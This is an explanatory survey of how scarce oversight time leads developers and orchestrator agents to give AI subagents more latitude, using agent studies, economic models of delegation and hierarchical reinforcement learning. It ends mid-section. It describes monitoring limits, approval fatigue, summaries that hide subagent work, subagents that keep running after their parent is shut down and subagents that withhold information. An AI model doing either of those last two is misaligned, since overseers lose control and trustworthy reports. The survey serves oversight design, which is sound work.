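# How Limited Oversight Capacity Leads Orchestrator Agents and Their Users to Delegate More Autonomy

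## How limited supervision time affects what agents are allowed to do

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, observes the result and plans again. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. A developer who wants a new feature may deal only with the orchestrator, which sends one subagent to search the code, another to write the change and a third to test it. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor support this arrangement.

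An overseer is a person, orchestrator or automated reviewer that checks an agent's work and can stop the agent. Its oversight bandwidth is the amount of checking it can do well in a given time. Agents easily produce more work than an overseer can check, and an obvious response is to let them do more without asking. The subject here is whether limited bandwidth causes people and orchestrators to do this, by what mechanism, and how far they can safely go.

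### Two layers of oversight

The person supervising an orchestrator has limited attention. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three quarters of an English word), while an average adult reads about 5. A single agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than a person reads, and judging code takes longer than reading it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what an overseer would have to follow besides the finished output, including the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other components. They warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

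An orchestrator supervising subagents is also limited by money and by its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the usual design, which Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MS-Eval*, each subagent works in its own context window with a restricted list of tools and sends back a short summary. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that splitting the work this way keeps any one window from growing too long but hides the subagent's intermediate steps from the orchestrator. Compression can also discard important details, a risk that *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) notes in its own design. An orchestrator that relies on these summaries is therefore judging the work without inspecting it directly.

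The orchestrator could open the files and look, but everything it reads takes up space in its context window. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemaClaw* that a model's reasoning gets worse well before the window is full. Near the limit, the surrounding software typically replaces older exchanges with a summary. In the system described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), this can happen while subagents are still running, and the orchestrator carries on from a summary of what they are doing. If a summary drops an instruction the user gave early on, there is no warning, and later steps build on the mistake.

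Cost also discourages close supervision, because the orchestrator is often the most expensive model in the system. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Fable 5 planning for cheaper Sonnet 5 workers reached 96 percent of Fable 5's solo performance at 46 percent of the cost, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. Every worker transcript that Fable 5 read in full would reduce that saving. Ding and colleagues, however, found that delegation generally raised costs and that its benefit depended on how well the main agent delegated. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* also cautions that teams often use several agents where one would do better.

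### What latitude consists of

An agent's latitude is the range of actions it may take without asking first and how long it may run before anyone checks it. It has four parts, which can change independently.

Permissions are the most visible part of an agent's autonomy. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, the main agent creates a subagent by fixing its instructions, its model, its tools and the file paths it may touch, which must lie within the main agent's own. Another part is the time between checks. The coding system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives each subagent its own budget of iterations so none can run forever. A third part is freedom to choose methods. An agent told to "make the page load faster" can choose almost any method, while one given pseudocode to fill in has almost no choice. The last part is freedom to create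 further agents. Ding and colleagues reserve the delegation tools for the main agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that agents created by other agents may keep running after somebody has shut down their parent.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes how much human involvement a system requires from how much it can reach and do. For example, a subagent that searches a codebase unattended for an hour with read-only access works for a long time without supervision but has few permissions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting permissions and checkpoints for each class of action (reading, reversible edits, outside messages, payments), since one agent may perform both trivial and consequential actions. A study that measures only how long agents run can miss a tightening of permissions over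 the same period.

### The time budget

A simple inequality captures the pressure on a human overseer:

n × r × t ≤ B

Here n is the number of agents, r the number of requests each agent makes per hour, t the minutes the overseer spends on each request, and B the minutes per hour available for reviewing. If five agents each make six requests an hour and each request takes two minutes to review, reviewing takes 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 minutes, which fills the overseer's whole hour.

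If the same person runs 20 agents, each agent's share of the hour drops from twelve minutes to three, which is too little for six requests at two minutes each. At two minutes per request, each agent can make only 1.5 requests an hour. If each agent still makes six, each request gets half a minute. Three requests at one minute each would also fit.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding sessions in parallel. One of them, much like the user in the five-agent case, had five or six sessions going at once and reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine." Three sessions at a time was the most common setup, used by 8 of the 14. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can operate at once the fan-out, and have their own equations for it.

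The inequality overstates how much an overseer can handle. It assumes that requests arrive evenly, but they bunch, so some agents wait while others get answers. It also leaves out the time needed to switch between sessions. One of the developers could not remember what instructions an earlier session had received. If recalling a session takes half a minute, each two-minute request takes two and a half, and the five agents above need 75 minutes of review every hour. And t also depends on r, because a tired reviewer reads worse, which is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that sending a reviewer more requests can give a less safe result.

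An orchestrator has a similar limit, measured in tokens. Ding and colleagues gave every agent in their tests a 128,000-token window and let a main agent launch up to 128 subagents at once. If all 128 subagents each returned a 1,000-token summary, the summaries alone would fill the main agent's window, leaving no room for the task, the plan or rechecking anything.

### Four ways to respond to overload

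Overseers who are over budget respond by giving agents more latitude (lowering r), reading less carefully (lowering t), running fewer agents (lowering n) or adding capacity (raising B).

Examples of people granting agents latitude are easy to find. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and then studied 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. Developers put more effort into planning so that agents could run unwatched, in one account for days, and one developer said the benefit was "free time to manage other agents." The plans often listed which files an agent could touch and what it had to leave alone. So these developers let agents run for longer but gave them less choice of method.

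OpenAI's Symphony is a more deliberate case of limited attention leading to longer unattended runs. It is an orchestrator that gives each open ticket on a task board its own Codex agent, which runs until the task is done. According to The Decoder, OpenAI developers had previously found it nearly impossible to run more than three to five sessions without constant switching. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, the engineer who built it writes that the team was "constrained on human attention" and that the tool was meant to break the ceiling of five sessions per person.

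When people read an agent's requests less carefully, the formal rules stay the same. The agent still asks and the person still answers, but the answer carries less and less information. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and concluded that these developers choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight, for instance by treating passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, the decline in care that comes with answering many permission requests. This fatigue can affect safety in much the same way as giving the agent more latitude, even though a log of approvals would appear to show full supervision.

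Running fewer agents gets less attention, perhaps because its effects are less visible. Most of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed kept to between two and four sessions, and one stuck to a single screen to keep track. Letting agents sit idle until the reviewer is free has much the same effect. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load per person. When the load exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, none of which gives agents more autonomy.

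Oversight capacity can come from more people, better tools or automated review. Long and colleagues built a dashboard for parallel sessions and tried it with 16 developers, who finished tickets 63 percent faster and supervised about one more agent at peak. Their sense of control did not significantly improve, which suggests that the tool saved time on keeping track of agents, not on judging their work. Automated review goes further by checking the work itself. Developers in the Reddit threads had one agent check another's code and return the faults until none were left. Cursor, the maker of the code editor, runs a classifier over agent actions that its allowlists and sandbox do not already cover. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something safer. Only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Oversight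 shifts from the user to the classifier, though to the user it looks as if the agent has more latitude. Whether this shift is good depends on what the classifier misses.

Scarce review time can lead an organisation to give its agents more autonomy, but an organisation just as short of time could instead limit the number of agents or pay for enough review.

### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim is that, of two overseers, the one with less review time per agent will grant more latitude if both have the same task, the same software settings, the same model with the same track record, and work that takes the same effort to check. For an orchestrator, the equivalent of less review time is less free context or a smaller budget. Scarcity-driven delegation is latitude on work that the overseer would have reviewed if there had been time. A busy person who lets agents run is not necessarily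 an example, because that person might have skipped the review anyway. Five other explanations fit the same behaviour.

Better models are the most obvious alternative to scarce supervision time as an explanation for greater autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without the user, from capability, which is how well it performs. But people have good reason to grant more autonomy when capability improves. The clearest evidence that capability isn't the full explanation comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases. Capability alone should have produced jumps, though gradual adoption of each new model would also smooth the growth. The finding gives little support to scarce supervision time in particular, since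 the explanations Anthropic suggests are growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

Safety guidance mainly explains greater autonomy as a result of trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that agents should earn autonomy through demonstrated reliability, but the same passage also makes the argument from scarce supervision time, accepting that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. Both explanations also fit Anthropic's data, which shows less human involvement on complex tasks. Anthropic says this is likely because step-by-step approval becomes impractical as steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the tool more.

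Overseers may give agents more autonomy for reasons other than scarce supervision time. If a test suite can show in seconds whether a change works, the overseer loses little by letting the agent run, and would not go back to line-by-line review even with a free afternoon. Others are impatient. The developers interviewed in *ParallelPilot* mostly started parallel sessions because they disliked waiting for one agent to finish, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that close oversight can defeat the purpose of having an agent that works alone. Impatience can also make supervision time scarce, as when a developer opens four more sessions out of boredom and then cannot keep up with five. Product defaults may account for some of the pattern without anyone making a deliberate trade-off. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting, so part of the rise in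 automatic approval among experienced users may just be people adjusting the tool to their taste.

These causes can work together. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story and so not a neutral source, quotes a manager at the Japanese internet company Rakuten whose agents now run overnight. Human judgment has become the constraint there, because "adding more agents doesn't add judgment." Yet the manager credits the longer runs to a model that checks its own work. The shortage of judgment gave people a reason to stop watching, and the better model made that tolerable. It may be impossible to tell which of them caused the agents' latitude unless one changes while the other stays the same.

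The available kinds of evidence differ in how directly they show whether limited supervision time leads people to delegate more. Economic models can show that the mechanism is coherent and what it predicts. Firm data can show whether busy managers delegate more, although firms choose both the workload and the delegation. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one learned policy directs another, researchers can set the penalty for intervening and observe the effect directly, though the setting is very different from an office. Experiments on people can randomly assign the number of machines or the review load, which rules out trust and defaults as causes of any difference, but many measure missed errors rather than how much autonomy people grant. Experiments on agent teams can do the same for context and cost. Framework documentation shows how much autonomy is possible and what the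 defaults are, but not why people choose a setting. Usage records show what people do at scale but don't separate the possible causes. Interviews reveal people's stated motives but can't show what the same person would have done with another free hour.

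## Economic models of managers with limited time, and the firm data behind them

In standard economic theory, a manager has little reason to delegate. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) attributes this to the revelation principle, a theorem about organisations whose members hold private information. It shows that a single centre can match the results of any division of authority if everybody reports what they know and follows the centre's instructions. The theorem assumes that sending and absorbing reports takes no time or effort. When the centre is short of time, delegation can produce better results. Economists disagree about how the shortage affects subordinates, who work harder in some models and slack off in others.

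### Referring only the hard problems

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, models a firm as a way to limit how much each worker has to learn. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and refer the rest to a manager who knows more. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers prepare the documents and partners handle the unusual points.

To put this in symbols, line up the problems from commonest to rarest on a scale from 0 to 1 and let each worker learn those up to z. F(z) is the share of incoming problems that a worker can then solve, and 1 − F(z) is the share that goes to the manager. Let h be the fraction of the manager's time that one worker would use up by referring everything. The manager's span of control, meaning the number of subordinates who report directly to one supervisor, is then

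n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z)))

If h is 0.1 and workers refer half their problems, each worker takes a twentieth of the manager's time, so the manager can serve 20 of them. To serve 50, the manager needs workers to refer no more than 20 percent of their problems. This calculation uses the time budget from the previous section, with the manager's total working time set to 1.

The formula does not specify why workers refer a smaller share of problems upward. In Garicano's theory, they do so because they learn more, but they could also know no more than before and simply guess. Suppose 50 subagents can each solve half of the problems they meet, and their orchestrator has time for only 20 percent. The subagents then handle the remaining 30 percent without knowing the answers or asking for help, which is a clear case of scarcity-driven delegation. The orchestrator would have the same span of 50 if the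 subagents could solve 80 percent themselves, so a wide span does not prove that subordinates are competent.

How much should workers learn? Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a compact version of the theory with one layer of workers and one of managers, in which somebody has to solve every problem. Write a for the cost of teaching a worker the whole range of problems, C for the cost of employing and training a manager, and f(z) for the frequency of the next problem on the list. The firm makes most profit by training workers up to the point where

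a = h × f(z) × C

The left side is the cost of teaching workers a little more, and the right side is the value of the manager's time that this saves. If asking becomes easier (h falls), the firm does better to train workers less and let managers decide more. If learning becomes easier for workers (a falls), they decide more and each manager oversees more people.

The same condition implies that as managers' time becomes more expensive (a higher C), the firm should teach workers to solve rarer problems and have them refer fewer to managers. If the frequency of problems falls linearly from the most common to the rarest, doubling C halves the range of problems that workers refer. Because the problems still referred are the rarest, the number of referrals falls to a quarter, and one manager can serve four times as many workers. It therefore makes economic sense to give workers more autonomy when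 supervision is scarce, but in this model the firm also trains them to solve the problems they no longer refer. A developer who turns on auto-approve because the queue is too long grants more autonomy without that training.

### Authority on paper and authority in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drops Garicano's assumption that workers want what the firm wants. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort finding out which of several projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows the projects, she picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal will probably benefit her somewhat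 and choosing without information could be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior still has formal authority.

The subordinate's effort satisfies

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where b is the subordinate's private gain from getting their way and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. A well-informed superior overrules people often, which makes it less worthwhile to prepare a proposal. With n subordinates, the superior's own effort satisfies

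(1 − αe)B = g′(nE)

B is the value the manager gets from her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite. Her cost function may differ from the subordinate's. As n grows, learning about any one project takes more effort, so she learns less about each and her subordinates try harder.

Suppose B and b both equal 1, α is one half, and the marginal cost of effort equals the level of effort. With two subordinates, the superior has a one in three chance of understanding each project, and each subordinate has a two in three chance. With five, the chances are one in nine and eight in nine. Subordinates' proposals then decide 79 percent of projects, up from 44 percent, although the superior keeps all her formal rights. Her expected return per project falls only from 0.56 to 0.51. It would have fallen to 0.41 if the subordinates had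 not tried harder, so their extra effort offsets two thirds of the loss.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation is always overloaded, meaning that the last subordinate hired would lower profits if everybody's effort stayed the same. The hire is still worthwhile because it leaves the superior less time to interfere, which encourages the other subordinates to work harder. Being too busy is more convincing than a promise to stay out of their decisions, which nobody would believe because an informed superior gains by overruling them. Announcing that she would take time off wouldn't help either, because she could always come back.

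In their model, a subordinate also gains real authority when a decision is urgent, because there is time for only a cursory investigation, and when there is a good measure of performance, because investigation is less necessary. They point to General Electric in the 1980s, where head office gave the mature businesses little attention and ran them through budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Ease of measurement could therefore explain subordinates' latitude instead of scarce time, and it fits the General Electric case at least as well.

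For people who supervise agents, the main lesson is that overload can shift control to the agents without anyone changing a permission. The developer still approves each request but no longer knows enough to refuse. To measure real authority, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and warn that the count misleads if subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. They also show that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate. This result matters to an overseer who relies on a subagent's own summary, if the subagent's aims have drifted from the task.

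Their model also covers a halfway arrangement called contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without approval, and the superior can stop the work later at a cost. She does so only when the loss from letting it continue is large. A coding agent that works unattended and submits its finished change for review has roughly this authority. The longer it has run, the more work is lost if the reviewer rejects the change, so the reviewer will let more small faults pass.

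### When less checking means less effort

An older group of models predicts that subordinates become less effective when managers have less time to supervise them. In Williamson's 1967 model, as described by Mookherjee, each manager has s subordinates and each layer of management loses some control over the layer below. If a fraction ā of effective output survives each step, a firm with n layers produces (ās)ⁿ⁻¹. With five subordinates per manager and 90 percent surviving, the 125 workers three steps below the owner produce as much as 91 would under perfect control. Williamson justified the loss by citing psychology experiments in which messages decayed as they passed from person to person, even though each person felt sure they had passed on everything important. In a later version of the model, ā falls as s rises, because a manager with more subordinates has less time for each.

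Calvo and Wellisz (1978) attributed the loss to shirking. In their model, supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, so each worker is less likely to be checked as the team grows. Workers lose pay for idle time only if a supervisor catches them, so they put in less effort as checks become less likely. An owner who keeps adding workers without adding supervisors ends up paying wages for almost no work. Hiring more supervisors helps, but they also need supervision.

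Calvo and Wellisz found that loss of control across these layers can limit the size of the firm if employees know when they are being monitored, but that adding layers imposes no limit if they cannot tell. The same hours of supervision are more effective when the checks are unannounced.

Aghion and Tirole explain why their model disagrees with the monitoring models. In a monitoring model, both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling company money or cheating on taxes, so more checking improves behaviour. In their model, nobody knows the best project until somebody has investigated, and interference discourages the subordinate from investigating. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the task, even for the same subordinate. An order to leave the production database alone fits the monitoring models, and enforcing it strictly doesn't discourage useful initiative.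 Finding out why a web page loads slowly is closer to Aghion and Tirole's case, at least for a human developer.

### What happens in firms

Bloom and colleagues tested Garicano's theory on manufacturers. They begin with two jobs that technology changed in opposite directions. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide on war and peace because it was so difficult to ask the government at home. Easier communication (a lower h in the theory) has since reduced the job largely to that of a spokesperson. Nurses now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they have better information to hand (a lower a).

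The data come from a telephone survey of plant managers in the summer of 2006. Bloom and colleagues used about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries, and had independent records of the software each firm used. The managers said how much they could invest without head office's approval and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They also said how many people reported to them directly, and whether workers set their own pace and divided up the tasks. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the firm was doing.

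Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's records of orders, stocks, machine failures and finances. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing, and their plant managers had more direct reports. Workers and plant managers both had less autonomy in firms with internal data networks, which make it easier to consult a superior. The networks' effect on the number of direct reports was unclear, which the theory also predicts, because workers ask more questions but each takes less time.

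Firms choose their software, perhaps to suit the way they already make decisions, so the causation behind these associations could run in reverse. Bloom and colleagues therefore used two sources of variation outside the firms' control. One was a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of resource-planning software began. The other was national telecoms regulation, which makes networks more expensive in some countries and matters most in industries that rely on them. The results were stronger with both methods. Neither method rules out other explanations. For example, regions near Walldorf may differ from distant ones in ways that also affect management.

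The two technologies have opposite effects, as Garicano's theory predicts, and this helps to rule out other theories. If head offices delegated only because they could not see what their plants were doing, either technology would improve their view and should lead to more central control. If the main problem were coordination between plants, either should let local managers coordinate among themselves and so gain autonomy. Bloom and colleagues also looked separately at multinationals, firms in several industries, and firms whose head office was away from the plant. Coordination should matter most in these firms, but the results were no different.

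The finding on networks indirectly supports the idea that scarce oversight leads to autonomy. When it became easier to consult superiors, they made more of the decisions, which suggests that the difficulty of asking had kept those decisions at lower levels. But the study examined how easy it was to consult a superior, not how many other people were competing for that superior's attention. A direct test would compare similar plants whose head offices have different workloads.

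Evidence on changes over time mostly concerns the number of management layers. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites two studies of firms that adopted or invested in AI. Ewens and Giroud (2025) studied more than 3,100 US public firms and found that they cut management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI became flatter, with a smaller share of middle and senior employees. If the workforce stays the same size, fewer layers mean wider spans. For example, 1,000 workers need three layers of managers when each manager can handle 10 people, but only two when each can handle 50.

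Flatter firms do not necessarily give workers more autonomy, however, because removing a layer of managers may move decisions either down to the workers or up to the top. Flattening may also have causes other than technology. Rajan and Wulf (2006) described an earlier trend towards fewer layers, which Guadalupe and Wulf (2008) attributed more to competition than to information technology.

### Adding AI to the hierarchy

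*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to Garicano's model of hierarchy. In the model, firms turn computing power into as many agents as they can pay for, all with the same fixed knowledge. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the constraint. All agents can give advice, but only autonomous ones can also do production work.

If autonomous agents know about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable people start handling exceptions for the agents, so other people have to take their problems to less knowledgeable human experts. If the agents know as much as the experts, the least knowledgeable people take their problems to the agents, and some of the experts go back to routine work.

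Total output is higher with autonomous agents in either case, though the least knowledgeable people gain more when AI may only advise. The extra output gives firms a motive to grant autonomy, because an AI that can only advise needs a person's time for every piece of production. But Ide and Talamàs assume that technology or regulation has already determined whether AI is autonomous, so their model does not show that busier managers allow more autonomy.

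Farach models the part of supervision that AI cannot take over. Without AI, each subordinate uses a fraction c₀ of a manager's time. AI reduces the routine part of this but leaves a floor, f, for consequential decisions that nobody can cheaply try out first. At a newspaper, for instance, AI can write up the minor items, but publishing a contested story remains an editor's decision. If K is the firm's stock of AI and γ measures how effectively it saves managers' time, the largest team one manager can handle is

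S = (1 + γK) / (c₀ + fγK)

Suppose a subordinate takes up 10 percent of a manager's time without AI and the floor, f, is 2 percent. The manager can then handle 10 people without AI, about 36 when γK reaches 9, and 48 when it reaches 99. However much AI the firm adds, the team cannot exceed 1/f, or 50 people. If the floor were zero, the same amounts of AI would allow teams of 100 and 1,000.

A firm close to the ceiling can hire more managers or declare that some of these decisions no longer need a person. Farach's model leaves out the second option because it treats f as a constant, but that option is how a shortage of oversight would lead to more autonomy for agents. A safer way to lower f is to run cheap parallel trials, which Farach points out can turn a judgment into a computation. If agents build two versions of a feature on separate branches, tests can show which is faster, so nobody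 has to guess. This works for page speed but not for the contested news story, because the newspaper cannot unpublish it. Farach assumed these floors rather than measuring them, and cautions that supervising AI agents may not follow the same cost pattern as supervising people.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) also derives flatter hierarchies and wider spans of control. The result holds only if the firm can remove a surplus layer of management without raising its costs. The model leaves out subordinates referring problems to their superiors, so it cannot show whether the remaining managers would have time to deal with those problems.

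*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm in which the span, the number of workers per expert, first narrows and then widens as AI improves. Suppose 20 workers send one expert a full day's worth of questions, and AI then does half of the workers' routine tasks. The firm now needs only 10 workers, but the hard cases keep coming and still require the expert, so the span falls from 20 to 10. As the AI improves further, the firm hires more skilled workers, who refer fewer questions, so each expert can serve more of them.

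In this version of the model, workers rather than managers check the AI's output. They can check only what they understand, so the firm wants more skilled workers. Where the AI assists the workers, or assists or replaces the experts, spans narrow because the firm can make do with less knowledgeable workers, who refer more problems. These spans include only people, not agents, so a smaller team does not mean closer supervision of the AI. The expert in the example may be responsible for as much work as before, with fewer people in between who might notice a mistake.

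Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that AI will leave local managers with less autonomy. Firms leave decisions to the manager of a café partly because head office does not know the neighbourhood's tastes and could not process the details of every branch. AI can extract such knowledge from sales data and give head office the capacity to use it. In their model, central ownership is more efficient whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a local manager's effort and α now stands for the share of that value the manager could produce alone. If a manager could produce a fifth of that value alone, central ownership is more efficient once joint direction raises the value by more than 60 percent.

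This prediction fits the idea that scarce oversight leads to autonomy. If overseers delegate because they lack capacity, they should take decisions back when they gain some. An orchestrator with a larger context window, or a developer with an automated reviewer, should leave less to the subagents' discretion. But if they use the new capacity to run more agents, that discretion may not shrink at all.

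### How software agents differ from employees

The models' calculations about referrals apply almost unchanged to an orchestrator, because its attention is also limited. The loss between layers that Williamson described closely resembles what happens when subagents send summaries upwards. Other parts of the models depend on features of human employees.

Learning is the clearest difference. Garicano's firm pays to train each worker separately, but subagents running on one model can share a lesson, such as a note explaining how the company formats its invoices. If the firm pays for a lesson once and 50 agents use it, the firm can justify teaching them to handle problems 50 times rarer than if it trained each agent separately. The agents then need less help because they know more, which is a better reason to give them autonomy than an overseer's lack of time. The saving is smaller in practice,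 because the note takes up space in every agent's context window.

Copying also weakens the case for referring problems upwards. Garicano's managers are useful because they know more than their workers. An orchestrator running on the same model as its subagents has no knowledge they lack, except what is in its context. It can answer questions about what the user asked for or what another subagent has already tried. But if a subagent can't answer a technical question, the orchestrator probably can't either, and referring it upwards uses the orchestrator's attention for little gain. Such questions should go to a stronger model or a person.

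Subagents also draw no wages. Aghion and Tirole note that, without a fixed cost per subordinate, a superior would hire an unlimited number. In the numerical example above, a completely unsupervised subordinate brings in 0.5 on average. If another subordinate costs less than that, hiring one is always profitable, and the attention each one gets shrinks towards zero. Cheap agents come close to this case. This conclusion assumes that an unsupervised proposal is good for the superior on average. That may not hold where an agent might delete a customer's records, because one bad action can outweigh many small gains.

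Subagents also don't respond to a busy boss as employees do. A subagent cannot lose pay for idling, and it gets no private reward for getting its way. Its training has largely settled its habits before the task begins, and it often cannot tell how many other agents the orchestrator is running. Less supervision should therefore neither increase nor reduce its effort. Aghion and Tirole's argument applies less well to subagents as a result, because initiative was what made overload worthwhile. Without it, the return per project in the example falls to 0.41, not 0.51. An overseer who gives agents more latitude saves time but should not expect them to try harder.

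The models also assume that subordinates know when they can't handle a problem. Garicano's workers refer the problems they cannot solve, and Aghion and Tirole's uninformed subordinate admits ignorance and recommends doing nothing. Generative AI often produces an answer anyway, and Xu and colleagues stress that its mistakes look like correct work to anyone without expertise in the subject. So some problems that should reach the overseer never do, and a drop in referrals may mean either that the agents have learned more or that they have become more confident.

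Finally, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Aghion and Tirole assume that subordinates' tasks are independent, so the superior learns nothing about the others from one person's failure. Suppose each of 50 agents does one task per round and fails on 2 percent of tasks. If the failures are independent, the overseer can expect about one per round. If all 50 agents share the same weakness, they may all succeed for 49 rounds and then all fail in the next. A shared weakness can be easier to find and fix, because one careful check can expose it in the whole group and one corrected instruction can remove it. But an overseer who has set aside only enough time for the average round will be overwhelmed when all 50 agents fail, and the 49 good rounds will have encouraged them to approve work without checking it.

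## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and the cost of intervening

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A program learning a video game, for example, observes the screen, moves the joystick and receives points. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from that state on, usually with later rewards counting for less. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper policy issues instructions and a lower policy takes many steps to carry out each one. Researchers can directly set the penalty for each new instruction.

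### Managers that set subgoals

Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), built a chain of managers to find a goal in a maze. The top manager covers the whole maze, each level below divides the regions above it into quarters, and the lowest level moves one square at a time. A manager can order the level below to move to the next region north, south, east or west, or to search the current region for the goal. It regains control only when the agent crosses a boundary between regions at the manager's own level, so a manager of large regions leaves its subordinates alone for longer.

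Their design rests on two principles. Under reward hiding, a sub-manager earns reward for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was sensible, and earns nothing if it disobeys, even if it happens to achieve its manager's goal. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the upper levels have learned to give good orders. Under information hiding, a manager receives the agent's position only at the coarse resolution of its own map and doesn't see how the levels below carried out the order. The sub-manager isn't told its manager's goal.

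An orchestrator that reads only summaries also relies on information hiding to reduce how much it has to process. Dayan and Hinton point out that a sub-manager that doesn't know the larger aim may miss a shortcut. More seriously, the manager's coarse map may leave out a detail that determines what happens next, which can make the problem insoluble for the manager.

In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than an ordinary one-level learner because it wasted many moves on impossible orders. It then overtook the ordinary learner, and the same happened after the experimenters moved the goal. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune the learning settings and advise caution about the comparison. Ahilan and Dayan's *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies* (2019) later put several workers under one manager at the same time. This scaled much better than giving all the agents a shared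 reward, provided the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

A feudal manager's attention costs nothing, however. The time between orders depends on the size of the regions, which the designer chose.

### Options and free interruption

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the field its standard way to describe a delegated task. An option has three parts:

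- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy directs the agent to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A designer can add a time limit so the option also ends if the door is stuck. When an option ends, the upper policy chooses another.

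Suppose the upper policy can interrupt an option that is still running. Let Q be the value of continuing the option from the present state, and V the value of choosing again. If Q is less than V, switching is better. Sutton and colleagues proved that an upper policy that switches in such states never does worse than one that always waits for the option to end, and does strictly better if it ever reaches such a state. The proof changes one decision at a time. Switching once and then always waiting as before cannot lower the value, because V is at least as large as the Q it replaces. Repeating this argument for each later decision gives the policy that always switches when switching is better.

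They illustrated the result with a navigation task in which each option heads for one of seven landmarks. The route took 600 steps when options ran until they reached their landmarks, and 474 when options were interrupted as soon as another looked better. The best possible route took 425 steps, so interruption eliminated 72 percent of the avoidable steps.

The theorem assumes that checking on a running option takes no effort. Sutton and colleagues consider the improvement to require almost no extra computation because the upper policy has already computed the values it compares. In the landmark task, checking at each of the 474 steps saves 126 steps of travel. If each check added the equivalent of 0.27 of a step, it would cancel the saving, and an upper policy that had to check at every step or never would do just as well to let the options run uninterrupted.

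### Putting a price on intervention

In the 1990s, designers usually had to supply the hierarchy themselves. MAXQ, a popular method of the time, required them to define the subgoals and subtasks, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025). The option-critic architecture (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) learns the options and their termination conditions from the reward. But its options tend to shrink until each lasts a single step, which eliminates the delegation.

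If the upper policy always picks the best option, V equals the value of that option, so Q can never exceed V. Ending an option early then loses no value, even when the option is the right one, because the upper policy can pick it again, so training never rewards making options last.

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) supplied a reason to let options run longer by applying a deliberation cost, η, each time an option ends and the upper policy has to choose again. The cost represents computing time, since a new choice may require a large neural network or a simulation, whereas continuing with an option takes almost no computation.

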